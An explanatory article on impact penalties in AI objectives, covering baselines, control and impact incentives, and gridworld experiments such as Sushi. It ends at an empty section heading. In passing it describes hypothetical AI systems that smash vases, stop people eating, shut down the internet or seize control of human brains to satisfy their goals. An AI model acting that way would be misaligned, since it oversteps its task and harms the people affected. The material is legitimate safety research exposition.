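# Impact penalties that keep a variable near its baseline in AI objectives

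## Why an objective may need a penalty for unrequested change

An impact penalty is a deduction from an AI system's score that grows as some variable in the world moves away from a baseline value. Designers add one to discourage changes that the system's task does not require. For example, a household robot fetching a parcel should not break a vase on the way. The idea comes from AI safety research, where it is also called impact regularisation. Most of the concrete work on it concerns reinforcement learning, which trains software using numerical rewards.

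### What a reward function leaves out

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment one step at a time. A state describes that environment at one moment, such as where the robot stands, whether the door is open, and whether the vase is whole. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The objective is the quantity the policy should maximize, normally the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for a little less than earlier ones. The designer writes the reward function, and training then searches for a policy with a high total.

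A reward function does not protect the variables it omits. Suppose a state consists of n variables and the reward depends on only k of them. Two policies with the same effect on those k variables earn the same total, even if one leaves the rest alone and the other does not. If ruining one of the other variables saves even a single step, the policy that ruins it scores higher, and the search will tend to settle on that policy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over any vase in its path. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that an optimiser will often push the omitted variables to extreme values.

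*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two tasks. In the first, an agent must get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands in the shortest path. In the second, the agent must make an omelette. With only the task reward, the agent does something irreversible in each case, breaking the vase in the first and the eggs in the second. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but the agent could spare the vase by taking a slightly longer path. The broken vase is therefore a side effect, which Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for the objective. A good objective has to discourage side effects while permitting the changes that the task requires.

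More training would not fix the vase case, because the fault lies in the reward. It would only make the robot take the short path more reliably. A robot that smashes a vase because it is still learning to steer has a different problem, which practice may cure. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses only side effects that would still occur if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the reward function.

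### The general form

One remedy is a flat prohibition, and designers of safe agents often use one. Krakovna and colleagues object that it is too rigid to serve as a general rule. If an agent must always keep its starting state within reach, it can never make the omelette, however high the reward for doing so. They put a price on change instead:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

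The agent incurs this penalty at every time step. The baseline is the point of comparison, such as the agent's starting state or the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure, d, determines which differences from the baseline count and by how much. The weight, λ, sets how much task reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

A suitable penalty weight λ can stop the agent from breaking the vase while still letting it make the omelette. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, the detour around the vase takes two extra steps, and a broken vase counts as one unit of deviation. The omelette earns 50 points and uses three eggs, each of which also counts as one unit. For simplicity, the penalty applies once, at the end. With λ = 5, breaking the vase saves 2 points but adds a 5-point penalty, so the agent walks around it. Using the eggs adds a 15-point penalty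 but earns 50 points, so the agent cooks. The same happens for any λ between 2 and about 16.7. Below that range the agent breaks the vase, and above it the agent doesn't make the omelette.

Nothing in the formula represents what the designer meant. The agent breaks the eggs and avoids the vase only because the omelette earns a large reward and the detour is short. If the detour took thirty steps, the same agent with the same λ would break the vase.

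The formula also implicitly requires the agent to make predictions, because when it chooses, it cannot observe the state that its action will produce or the one that would follow if it did not act. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, therefore add a prediction model to the list of things an agent needs, and they would count only the effects that such a model could predict. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an example of an effect that should not be counted. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and changes the result by serving apricots instead of biscuits. The consequences are large, but many other trivial events could have caused them.

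### Why a general term and not a list

A designer can deduct points for breaking the vase. Amodei and colleagues accept this, but note that the environment could hold many other things to protect, such as an electrical socket that the robot might short out or walls that it might damage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, makes the same complaint that writing out every such constraint is laborious and the result is brittle.

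Armstrong and Levinstein add that the list has to grow with the power of the system. A weak AI with the goal of filtering spam will filter spam, but a very powerful one could also satisfy the goal by shutting down the entire internet. Designers who add a clause against killing people then need one against imprisoning them, and after that clauses about happiness and free will. A list that was long enough for one system may have gaps for a more powerful one, which can do things that nobody previously had reason to forbid.

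The difficulty resembles the frame problem in AI, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A logical description of an action has to state both what the action changes and everything it leaves unchanged. A description of moving a box, for example, must somehow establish that the lamp and the walls are still in place. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, extend the problem to rewards, where designers tend to specify the task and forget to specify what should stay the same. If nothing is specified about a vase, a reasoning program can't draw any conclusion about it, whereas an optimiser may break it.

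A penalty on change replaces all the missing statements with one default, that the agent should leave things as they are unless changing them earns enough task reward to outweigh the penalty. Lindner and colleagues explain the penalty's role by splitting the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should behave in the environment, whatever its task. Designers can specify the task part fairly easily, since they built the agent for that task. The other part has to cover everything else that could happen, and the penalty roughly approximates it. The same penalty may also be reusable across tasks. Amodei and colleagues observe that a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but neither should knock over the furniture.

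This reasoning assumes that the present state is worth keeping. Shah and colleagues argue that it usually is, at least in part, because people have been acting in the environment and have arranged it to suit themselves. If someone lives in a room with an intact vase, they have presumably been walking around it. Amodei and colleagues rely on the same idea when they expect a random change to be much more likely to be very bad than very good. This claim is about averages, so a penalty based on it also discourages changes that people would welcome.

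Shah and colleagues' 2019 experiments show a benefit and a drawback of penalising all change. Their algorithm uses the same assumption differently. It infers from the state of the room what the resident seems to care about, and adds that to the task reward. They compared it with two penalties on change in a handful of simulated rooms. In one room, the vase stood far from any route the resident would have taken, so finding it intact was no evidence that the resident cared about it. The inferring agent broke the vase, at least when the algorithm knew where the resident had started, while both penalised agents went around it. In another room, the resident wanted a toy train to keep running, which required a fresh battery every ten steps, but the task reward covered only standing at a door. One of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, so the algorithm inferred that the resident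 wanted it to run, and its agent kept the train supplied. The penalised agents let the train stop because moving a battery counted as a change. The researchers designed these rooms to bring out such contrasts, so the results do not show how often either case would arise in practice.

A general impact penalty may reduce how much a designer has to specify about human values, though it may not remove the need entirely. *Low impact*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that "minimal side effects" may have a much simpler core than "avoid bad impacts", even if some subtlety remains. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna similarly describes the work as "minimalistic value alignment", meaning that an agent that does not do exactly what people want might at least avoid catastrophe. But she doubts that any measure could ignore human preferences entirely and still be useful. She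 cites Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but it matters if the water is special in some way, and only information about what people value can distinguish the two cases. Krakovna is unsure whether that information is any easier to learn than human values in general, but she suggests that people can more easily interpret a reward function with a distinct low-impact part.

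### Where the idea came from

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, published a request for help titled *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*. Amodei and colleagues later credited it as an informal discussion of the problem. Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein then developed the idea in their paper on low-impact AI, which is dated 2015 and appeared online in 2017. Its objective takes the form given above, a task utility minus a weighted penalty. The penalty compares the world in which a signal switches the AI on with the world in which the signal fails.

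Armstrong and Levinstein proposed measuring the difference by describing the world with millions or even billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. They also wanted the task utility to have an upper bound that is not too hard to approach, because an AI with an unbounded goal could accept any penalty in return for enough paperclips. Krakovna considers the paper more philosophical and credits it with introducing the comparison to a world in which the AI does nothing.

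In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented avoiding side effects to machine-learning researchers as one of five research problems. The paper stressed that a penalty should still allow an agent to have an impact, but make it prefer ways of reaching its goal with few side effects, or perhaps give it a limited budget of impact. It also outlined an experiment in which an agent moves a block through a field of vases, with a new random layout each time, to test whether it learns to avoid the vases without explicit instruction.

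Few researchers took this up at first. In a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Matthew Barnett reviewed the first five years of work after Armstrong's suggestions and covered only four papers, including the original article. The pace then picked up. Barnett considers two papers the most significant. The first, by Krakovna and colleagues, initially appeared in 2018 and proposed relative reachability, which penalizes the agent for cutting off states it could otherwise have reached. The second, *Conservative Agency* (2019), by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalizes the agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Researchers could now compute a penalty in a small simulated world and watch what the agent did.

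### Low impact and few side effects

The early papers mix two aims that can conflict. Armstrong (2017) separates them in the post *Low impact versus low side effects*. Both approaches penalise the weighted distance of a great many variables from a baseline, but they choose the weights for different purposes.

Armstrong uses the surface temperature of Venus as a test case. Suppose it rises by one degree while an AI is working on a cure for cancer. As a side effect this hardly matters, since people would gladly accept the warming in exchange for the cure, so a penalty on side effects should give the variable a low weight. But if the goal is to keep the AI's impact low, the change is a disaster. Only an immensely powerful AI could affect something so distant and massive, so the change is evidence that containment has failed, and the variable deserves a very high weight. The reverse is true of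 an heirloom vase, whose loss has a trivial impact on the world but is exactly what a penalty on side effects is meant to prevent.

Low impact and few side effects also differ in their baselines. A low-impact AI can reach its baseline by doing nothing. Armstrong concedes that this makes the approach closer to "no impact", so designers need special tricks to get useful work out of the system. Naiff and Goel illustrate the aim with a problem from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate "and do nothing else". For few side effects, the natural baseline is a world with the task done and nothing else wrong, such as a world without cancer and without any terrible consequences of the cure. The AI may be unable to get near such a world. It then has to accept larger deviations in some variables to get smaller ones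 in others, and people might not like the trade-off. In Armstrong's extreme example, the AI takes control of everyone's brain. This moves a few variables away from the baseline, such as the amount of metal in people's heads, but lets the AI steer all human behaviour so that the other variables end up close to it.

Krakovna and colleagues' penalty combines elements of both approaches. It is meant to prevent side effects, but an idle agent can match a do-nothing baseline exactly, and the wanted change enters the objective only through the task reward. The broken eggs can therefore add to the deviation just as the broken vase does, although only the vase is a side effect.

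## How the penalty changes the agent's incentives

The agent breaks eggs to earn its reward for the omelette, but it breaks the vase only as a side effect of taking the quickest route. A penalty on change applies to both, though it affects the agent's incentives differently in each case. Researchers describe these incentives with causal influence diagrams, which trace how a decision can affect the reward and other variables.

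### Drawing a decision problem

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. A decision node, usually a rectangle, represents the agent's choice. A utility node, usually a diamond, represents a quantity the agent maximises, such as the task reward. All other variables are chance nodes, which Carey (2024) calls structure nodes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. An arrow into a chance or utility node comes from a variable that directly affects it. An arrow into the decision node comes from a variable the agent observes before choosing. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

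Take an agent that runs a hydroelectric dam and decides each morning how much water to release. Its task reward is the day's revenue from electricity. The diagram looks like this:

- release → turbine flow → revenue
- electricity price → revenue
- release → lake level ← rain

The release is the decision node, revenue is the utility node, and the other four variables are chance nodes. In a real dam, the lake level affects how much power a given flow produces, but this example leaves that effect out to keep the model small.

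The diagram shows which variables depend on which, but not by how much. Carey therefore adds a function for each chance and utility node and a probability distribution over the random factors behind them. Once a policy fixes the agent's choice, one can compute what the lake level would have been under a different release with the same random factors. The definitions of the two incentives below use this kind of comparison.

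### Control incentives

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its utility depends on how its decision affects that variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues called this a control incentive in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), and *Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced the longer name. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the test by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable, and the other has all the remaining effects. The incentive exists if changing the first copy alone would change the agent's utility.

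In symbols, let X(a) be the value that the variable X would take if the agent chose a instead of its actual decision. Let U[X(a)] be the utility that results if the actual decision stands but X has the value X(a). There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some situation s can arise in which some alternative a gives

E(U[X(a)] | s) ≠ E(U | s)

Here E is the expected value and s is what the agent observes before it decides.

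Suppose that each centimetre of lake water sent through the turbines earns 10, and that the turbines can take at most 20 centimetres a day. With no penalty, the agent releases all 20 and earns 200. If only the turbine flow were changed to what it would have been with no release, revenue would fall to 0, so the agent has a control incentive on the flow. If only the lake level were changed in this way, the lake would stay full while water still ran through the turbines, and revenue would remain 200. The agent therefore has no control incentive on the level, even though it lowers the level every day.

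The electricity price fails the test for another reason. The agent would earn more at a higher price, but no release changes the price, so X(a) is always the same as X. An older concept, value of control, ignores this obstacle. It is the utility the agent would gain if it could set the variable directly. In Everitt and colleagues' example, Mr Jones is deciding whether to water his lawn and would value control of the weather, though none of his decisions can affect it. Carey and colleagues object that incentives defined this way overstate what shapes behaviour. A chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

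The diagram alone is often enough to show whether a control incentive is possible. According to Carey's theorem, a diagram admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path from the decision to a utility node passes through X or ends at X. "Admits" means that at least one choice of functions for that diagram produces the incentive.

The proof has two cases. If no path runs from the decision through X to utility, then either the decision does not affect X or X does not affect utility. Replacing X with X(a), its value under decision a, therefore cannot change utility, so there is no incentive. If such a path exists, let the decision be 0 or 1 and let every variable along the path copy the one before it. The only optimal decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1. Setting X to X(0) lowers utility to 0, so the incentive is present.

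The incentive therefore requires a path, but a path doesn't guarantee the incentive. For example, on a day when the price of electricity is zero, the turbine flow still lies on the path to revenue, but the agent has no reason to control it.

### Impact incentives

If designers looked only for control incentives, they would miss the drained lake. Carey's thesis adds a second concept, the impact incentive, in a chapter that is also a paper with Langlois, van Merwijk, Legg and Everitt, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. The definition requires a baseline policy π₀, a distance function d and a threshold c greater than zero. There is an incentive to impact X if, for every optimal policy π,

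E[d(X under π, X under π₀)] > c

for some setting of the random factors. The two values of X share the same random factors, so a rainy day under one policy is compared with the same rainy day under the other. As printed, the definition applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision. This must be a slip, since the distance for such variables is always zero, and the theorem that follows requires the opposite.

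Suppose the dam's baseline policy is to release nothing. Every optimal policy lowers the lake by 20 centimetres, so the lake level has an impact incentive for any threshold below 20 centimetres, even though the agent gains nothing from the lower level. The turbine flow also has an impact incentive, but the agent changes the flow in order to earn revenue.

The graphical criterion is correspondingly looser. A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. The two may lie on separate branches. If X is not downstream, it has the same value under every policy. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline policy, whose distance from itself is zero.

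Carey describes the impact incentive as covering every variable with a control incentive, plus those that the agent changes as a side effect. This is true of the graphical criteria but can fail for a particular baseline policy. Suppose the electricity price is negative one day, so feeding power into the grid costs the dam money. The best policy is to release nothing, as the baseline policy does, so there is no impact incentive on the flow. But the agent does have a control incentive on the flow, because a larger one would lose money. A penalty can also give an agent a strong reason to control a variable that it never moves.

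### How much change each penalty leaves

The size of an incentive depends on the functions, so neither graphical criterion gives it. Suppose we add a penalty on the lake level to the dam's objective, and it doesn't rain. The agent lowers the lake δ centimetres below its baseline, where δ is at most 20. The task reward is 10δ.

With a quadratic penalty, the total is 10δ − λδ². Each further centimetre adds 10 to the reward and about 2λδ to the penalty, so the added penalty is close to zero while the lake is nearly full. The agent keeps releasing water until the two amounts are equal, at δ = 5/λ. With λ = 1 it lowers the lake by 5 centimetres, for a total of 50 − 25 = 25. With λ = 5 it stops at 1 centimetre, for a total of 10 − 5 = 5. No finite weight brings δ to zero, because a small enough release always adds more reward than penalty.

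With an absolute penalty, the total is 10δ − λ|δ|, which for a falling lake equals (10 − λ)δ. Each centimetre of fall now brings the same net gain or loss, however far the lake has fallen. The agent therefore releases as much as the turbines can take if λ is below 10 and nothing if λ is above 10. If λ is exactly 10, it is indifferent to how much it releases.

| λ | Lake falls by, quadratic penalty | Lake falls by, absolute penalty |
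|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 cm (the maximum) | 20 cm |
| 1 | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| 5 | 1 cm | 20 cm |
| 9 | 0.56 cm | 20 cm |
| 11 | 0.45 cm | 0 cm |
| 50 | 0.1 cm | 0 cm |

Under the quadratic penalty, the agent's incentive to lower the lake starts at full strength, weakens as the deviation grows, and reverses once the deviation exceeds 5/λ. The absolute penalty reduces the incentive by the same amount at every depth. As the designer raises λ, the lake rises gradually under the quadratic penalty. Under the absolute penalty, the releases don't change until λ passes 10, and then they stop.

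The agent's behaviour is also more sensitive to changes in reward under the absolute penalty when λ is near the threshold. Suppose the electricity price doubles, so that each centimetre earns 20. Under the quadratic penalty with λ = 5, the agent lowers the lake by 2 centimetres instead of 1. Under the absolute penalty with λ = 11, it goes from releasing nothing to releasing all 20 centimetres.

This jump happens because the reward and the penalty both grow linearly. If the first centimetre instead earned about 10 and later ones earned steadily less, reaching zero at the twentieth, an absolute penalty with λ = 5 would stop the agent at 10 centimetres, halfway down. An absolute penalty with λ at 10 or more would still prevent any release, whereas a quadratic penalty would allow a small one.

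Without a penalty, the impact incentive exists for thresholds up to 20 centimetres. The quadratic penalty lowers this limit to 5/λ. The absolute penalty removes the incentive at every threshold once λ exceeds 10.

Carey claims more generally that a penalised objective produces the smallest possible impact incentive for a given level of expected task reward. (The thesis prints the penalty with a plus sign, which would reward deviation, but its argument needs a minus.) If another policy earned the same task reward with a smaller expected deviation, it would score higher on the penalised objective, so the agent would have chosen it instead. This holds for any positive λ and any deviation measure, as long as the same measure defines the impact. The remaining impact can still be large, since a large enough task reward outweighs the penalty, as a contributor notes in the comments on *Overcoming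 Clinginess in Impact Measures*.

### The control incentive that the penalty creates

Before the penalty, no arrow led out of the lake level. The penalty adds a utility node and an arrow into it:

release → lake level → penalty

The task alone gave the agent no reason to care about the lake level. The penalty adds a path from the decision through the lake level to utility, so the level now meets the criterion for a control incentive. Carey concludes more generally that once designers penalise deviations in a variable the agent affects, the agent will try to control that variable to keep it near its baseline.

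Under the quadratic penalty with λ = 1, the agent lowers the lake by 5 centimetres and gets a total of 25. If the lake were full and everything else stayed the same, the penalty would disappear and the total would be 50. Under the absolute penalty with λ = 11, the agent releases nothing and gets a total of 0. If the lake were 20 centimetres lower and the agent had earned no revenue, the total would be −220. With this penalty, the agent has no impact incentive on the level but a large control incentive.

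Carey's discussion of intent leads to the same result. Suppose an agent chooses one policy over a worse one. Under a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, it intends to influence a variable if the worse policy would have done at least as well with the variable fixed at its outcome under the chosen policy. Without the penalty, the dam agent does not intend to influence the lake level. With the quadratic penalty and λ = 1, it prefers releasing 5 centimetres, which gives a total of 25, to releasing 20, which gives −200. If the lake were certain to fall by only 5 centimetres either way, releasing 20 would give 200 − 25 = 175, and the agent would choose that. It therefore releases less water in order to protect the lake level, so its influence on the level is intentional.

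An agent with a reason to hold a variable in place may have ways to do so besides using less of it. Suppose the dam has a pump that can refill the lake from a nearby stream, and each centimetre pumped subtracts 1 from the agent's total. Without a penalty, the agent would never run the pump, because a higher lake earns nothing. With the quadratic penalty and λ = 1, its best plan is to send the full 20 centimetres through the turbines and pump 19.5 centimetres back. This raises its total from 25 without the pump to about 180. The lake ends the day half a centimetre below its baseline, but the stream has lost the water pumped into the lake.

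The graphical criterion predicts this spread. Any variable through which the agent can affect the lake level, such as the amount it pumps, now also lies on a path to utility. The change to the stream is a new side effect that exists only because of the penalty on the lake. A penalty that also covered the stream would make pumping less attractive, which is one argument for the broad deviation measures in the early proposals, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's, which covers millions of variables.

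The agent may also act against changes that it did not cause. If the baseline is the lake's level on the first morning, the agent has a reason to pump water in during a drought and release it after a storm. *Towards a New Impact Measure* summarises an earlier form of this concern, that an agent that penalises itself for effects on the world has an incentive to stop the environment and any other agents in it from producing those effects. How much the agent interferes depends mainly on the baseline.

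Whether the agent's incentive to control the variable is a fault depends on what the designers want. Carey recommends an impact penalty when they have a clear idea of how a variable should behave and want to prevent drift from any source. For example, a town that needs its lake held at a fixed level to avoid floods would want an agent to control the level. If the designers only want the agent not to exploit the variable, the penalty does more than they want. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) distinguishes an agent that does not intend to affect a part of the world from one that tries not to influence it and from one that tries to keep it constant. The paper's method, a path-specific objective, removes the control incentive by leaving out the effects that run through the variable.

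Carey's diagram of the penalty shows two versions of the world, one under the agent's policy and one under the baseline policy, and the penalty depends on the variable in both. In practice, nobody can observe both versions. Carey suggests instead comparing the variable's probability distributions under the two policies, which experiments can estimate separately. The comparison would use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

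Penalizing the divergence between the distribution of lake levels and its baseline ignores when each level occurs. Suppose the lake would be high on half of all days and low on the others without the agent, and the agent swaps the high and low days. The distribution is unchanged, so the divergence is zero, even though the agent has changed the level on every day.

### A means, a by-product and a variable out of reach

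The effect of a penalty depends on where the variable sits in the diagram before designers add it.

The agent can earn revenue only by changing the turbine flow. A path therefore already ran through the flow to the task reward, and the agent had an incentive to control the flow before the penalty was added. The penalty adds a second path with the opposite effect, which changes only the flow value that the agent aims for. Whenever the penalty makes the agent hold the flow closer to its baseline, the agent loses revenue.

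The lake level is a by-product, like the broken vase, so the penalty creates a control incentive where there was none. The agent may lose very little task reward if it can reach the same result without the change, as the robot can by walking around the vase. But a by-product can also be hard to avoid. Without a pump, the lake level falls in proportion to the release, and a quadratic penalty with λ = 5 cuts revenue from 200 to 10. A penalty of the same size on the flow would cut revenue by the same amount.

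The agent cannot affect the electricity price, so a penalty on the price subtracts the same amount from the agent's objective whatever the agent does. The penalty therefore doesn't change the agent's decision, and it creates neither a control incentive nor an impact incentive.

That can change as the agent's abilities grow. If the same software ran every dam in the country, its releases might move the price, and the diagram would need an arrow from the release to the price. The penalty would then give the agent a reason to keep the price near its baseline. Armstrong's high weight on the temperature of Venus works this way.

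### When the diagram misleads

These results describe optimal policies in models that people have drawn as diagrams. Carey's thesis is theoretical and includes no experiments with AI systems. A diagram that shows no incentive can also provide less assurance than it seems to.

One reason is that one variable can act as a proxy for another. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of a control incentive is meaningful in practice only if there are no such proxies. Without a penalty, for example, the dam agent has no control incentive on the lake level, but it has one on the turbine flow, which lowers the lake. It therefore makes the same releases as an agent whose goal is to empty the lake.

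The criteria also cover one decision at a time, while a reinforcement learning agent makes many. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply them anyway. An analyst can assume that every other decision follows a fixed policy, but the result can then depend on that policy. The analyst can also treat the whole policy as one large decision, but then can't tell which individual decision an incentive belongs to.

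Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that opens on 9 and 9. The agent has a control incentive on the second digit if it has set the first to 9, but not if it has set the first to 8, because the second digit then makes no difference. Graphs can still rule incentives out. Carey proves that if an analyst treats all the other decisions as chance nodes and the relevant criterion fails, the agent lacks the incentive at the remaining decision, whatever it does at the others.

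Whether an effect is a means or a by-product can depend on what the modeller counts as the agent. Carey's example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, uses Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent and actual reward is its utility, the next state of the world lies on the path from action to utility, and there can be a control incentive on it. But the modeller could instead count only the component that picks the action as the agent. Its utility is then the estimated reward, which depends on the current state and the action. The next state is no longer on the path, so the diagram no longer shows a control incentive on it.

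The two models describe the same physical system. As Carey points out, any harmful influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the objective as before. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case, in which one component chooses actions and another scores them. The first component behaves as if it were trying to control the state, although it doesn't meet the criterion for a single agent with a single decision.

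The impact incentive depends less on this choice, because the next state and a utility node are downstream of the action in both models of the Q-learner, which satisfies the looser criterion. An impact penalty has the same advantage over a method that targets only control incentives. It measures how far the variable has moved, so designers don't first have to decide whether the agent moved it on purpose.

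## Choosing the baseline

The penalty on the lake level gives the dam agent a reason to keep the lake near its baseline, so the agent's behaviour depends on what that baseline is. Researchers have mostly used three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since it began. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action.

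Suppose the lake starts at 100 centimetres, rain adds 3 centimetres a day, and the agent releases 5 centimetres a day. After two days the lake stands at 96.

| Baseline | Level for comparison | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 cm | 4 cm too low |
| Inaction | 106 cm | 10 cm too low |
| Stepwise inaction | 101 cm | 5 cm too low |

The starting-state figure combines the effects of the rain and the releases, which partly cancel. The inaction figure is the sum of both days' releases. The stepwise figure covers only the second day's release, because its baseline starts from the lake's level of 98 after the first day and adds the second day's rain to reach 101.

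The three baselines also differ in how much prediction they require. The starting-state baseline requires none, because the program only has to store that state. The inaction baseline requires simulating the world with an idle agent from the beginning up to the present, and errors can build up over that time. The stepwise baseline requires simulating a single idle step from the previous state.

In most experiments, "doing nothing" is a special action, the no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein instead imagined a world in which the AI is never switched on. Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. For example, a robot standing idle in a corridor still blocks it.

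*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and linked each of the three baselines to an assumption about how the world comes to be in good order. A designer who chooses the starting state assumes that the world was already well arranged when the agent arrived. A designer who chooses inaction assumes that processes already under way would have arranged it well. A designer who chooses stepwise inaction assumes that people and processes keep rearranging it in response to what the agent does. For example, if a robot clears a blocked corridor and the residents start using it, their new route differs from the inaction baseline for as long as the robot runs, but the stepwise baseline includes the new route from the next step on.

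### Interference under the starting-state baseline

The starting-state baseline works well if the agent is the only source of change. Some older methods for safe exploration use it by training the agent to be able to return to where it began. But most environments also change on their own. Clock hands move, food gets eaten, and people's tastes shift as they age. A penalty based on the starting state counts these changes as deviation, so the agent can raise its total score by preventing them.

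A small calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a variable would drift upwards by 3 if left alone. The agent can push it by an amount a, at a cost of a², and there is no task. With the starting value as the baseline and a quadratic penalty, the agent's total is

−a² − λ(3 + a)²

The total is highest where its slope is zero, which gives

a = −3λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the best push is −1.5. The agent loses 2.25 in effort and 2.25 in penalty, a total of 4.5, whereas it would lose 9 if it did nothing.

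| λ | Best push | Remaining drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.27 | 2.73 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | −2.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | −2.97 | 0.03 |

Raising the penalty weight λ, as a cautious designer would, makes the agent interfere more. This also happens with an absolute penalty, where the agent's best push is −λ/2 until it cancels the whole drift at λ = 6.

If the baseline is instead the value the variable would drift to without the agent, the penalty is λa² and the total is −(1 + λ)a², so the best push is 0 for every λ.

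Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn this into a general test. They set the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty (or any other added term) remains. An interference incentive exists if some policy then scores higher than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The test assumes that an agent should depart from the default course of events only to complete its task, so without a task it should have no reason to do so. In the drift example, if the agent's own costs were also set to zero, the best push would be −3, so the starting-state penalty fails the test.

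The inaction baseline passes the test in any environment without randomness. An idle agent matches it exactly at every step, so the agent's penalty is always zero, the lowest possible. The same holds for the stepwise inaction baseline.

Interference also appears when there is no baseline at all. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method rewards the agent for keeping possible later tasks achievable, such as putting flowers in a vase that it might otherwise break. Without a baseline, this gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is eating, because a later task might involve the food. Their smallest example has two states and two possible later tasks, one for reaching each state. The first state turns into the second by default, and the agent can block the change but could never reverse it. The agent has an incentive to block it whenever

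F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the later task will require the first or the second state. The discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless the later task is at least 100 times as likely to require the second state as the first.

### The Sushi experiment

In 2018 and 2019, Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value estimate for every action in every state. In each training run of 10,000 episodes, the agent began by acting at random, did so less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and stopped doing so for the last 1,000. The program computed the inaction baselines from a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

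Each room also had a performance score, hidden from the agent, that reflected what the designers wanted. For every penalty in every room, the researchers tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average score over the last 100 episodes. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and rescaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour.

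This procedure shows every penalty at its best. A designer who had such a score could use it as the reward, so the successes are weak evidence of how easy it is to find a good λ in practice. The failures are more informative because they occurred at all eight weights.

The researchers combined each baseline with three measures of deviation. The simplest, unreachability, is the difficulty of getting from the actual state to the baseline state. Relative reachability measures lost access to other states, and attainable utility measures changes in the ability to pursue other goals.

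In the Sushi room, a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8, so it left the dish alone most of the time.

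With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. From the starting state, the agent can reach states in which the sushi dish exists, but it can't once the person has eaten the sushi. Moving the dish off the belt avoids this loss, so the penalties made the agent do consistently what it had otherwise done only occasionally and by accident. With either inaction baseline, every measure scored close to 1, because the person eats the sushi in the baseline too.

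Unreachability was an exception and did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline. The belt keeps moving, so the agent can never return to the exact starting state. The penalty therefore stays at its maximum of 1 whatever the agent does, and the agent has no reason to prefer one route to the other. This is hardly an advantage of the measure, because the penalty would also fail to discourage any other damage in that room.

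The agent lost nothing by interfering in this room, so the result shows the direction of the penalty's effect but not its strength. A later version of the room, in the 2020 paper, is a tougher test because the agent had to take a longer path to reach the dish. With the future-task reward and no baseline, the agent still interfered in every episode, but it never did once an inaction baseline was added. When a small neural network estimated the future-task reward, the agent averaged 0.64 interferences per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it. The researchers had no exact model of inaction in these runs, so they estimated its outcomes from the times the agent had done nothing by chance. In states where the agent had not yet tried doing nothing, they assumed that nothing would change. In these rooms, this method worked about as well as an exact model.

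### Offsetting under the inaction baseline

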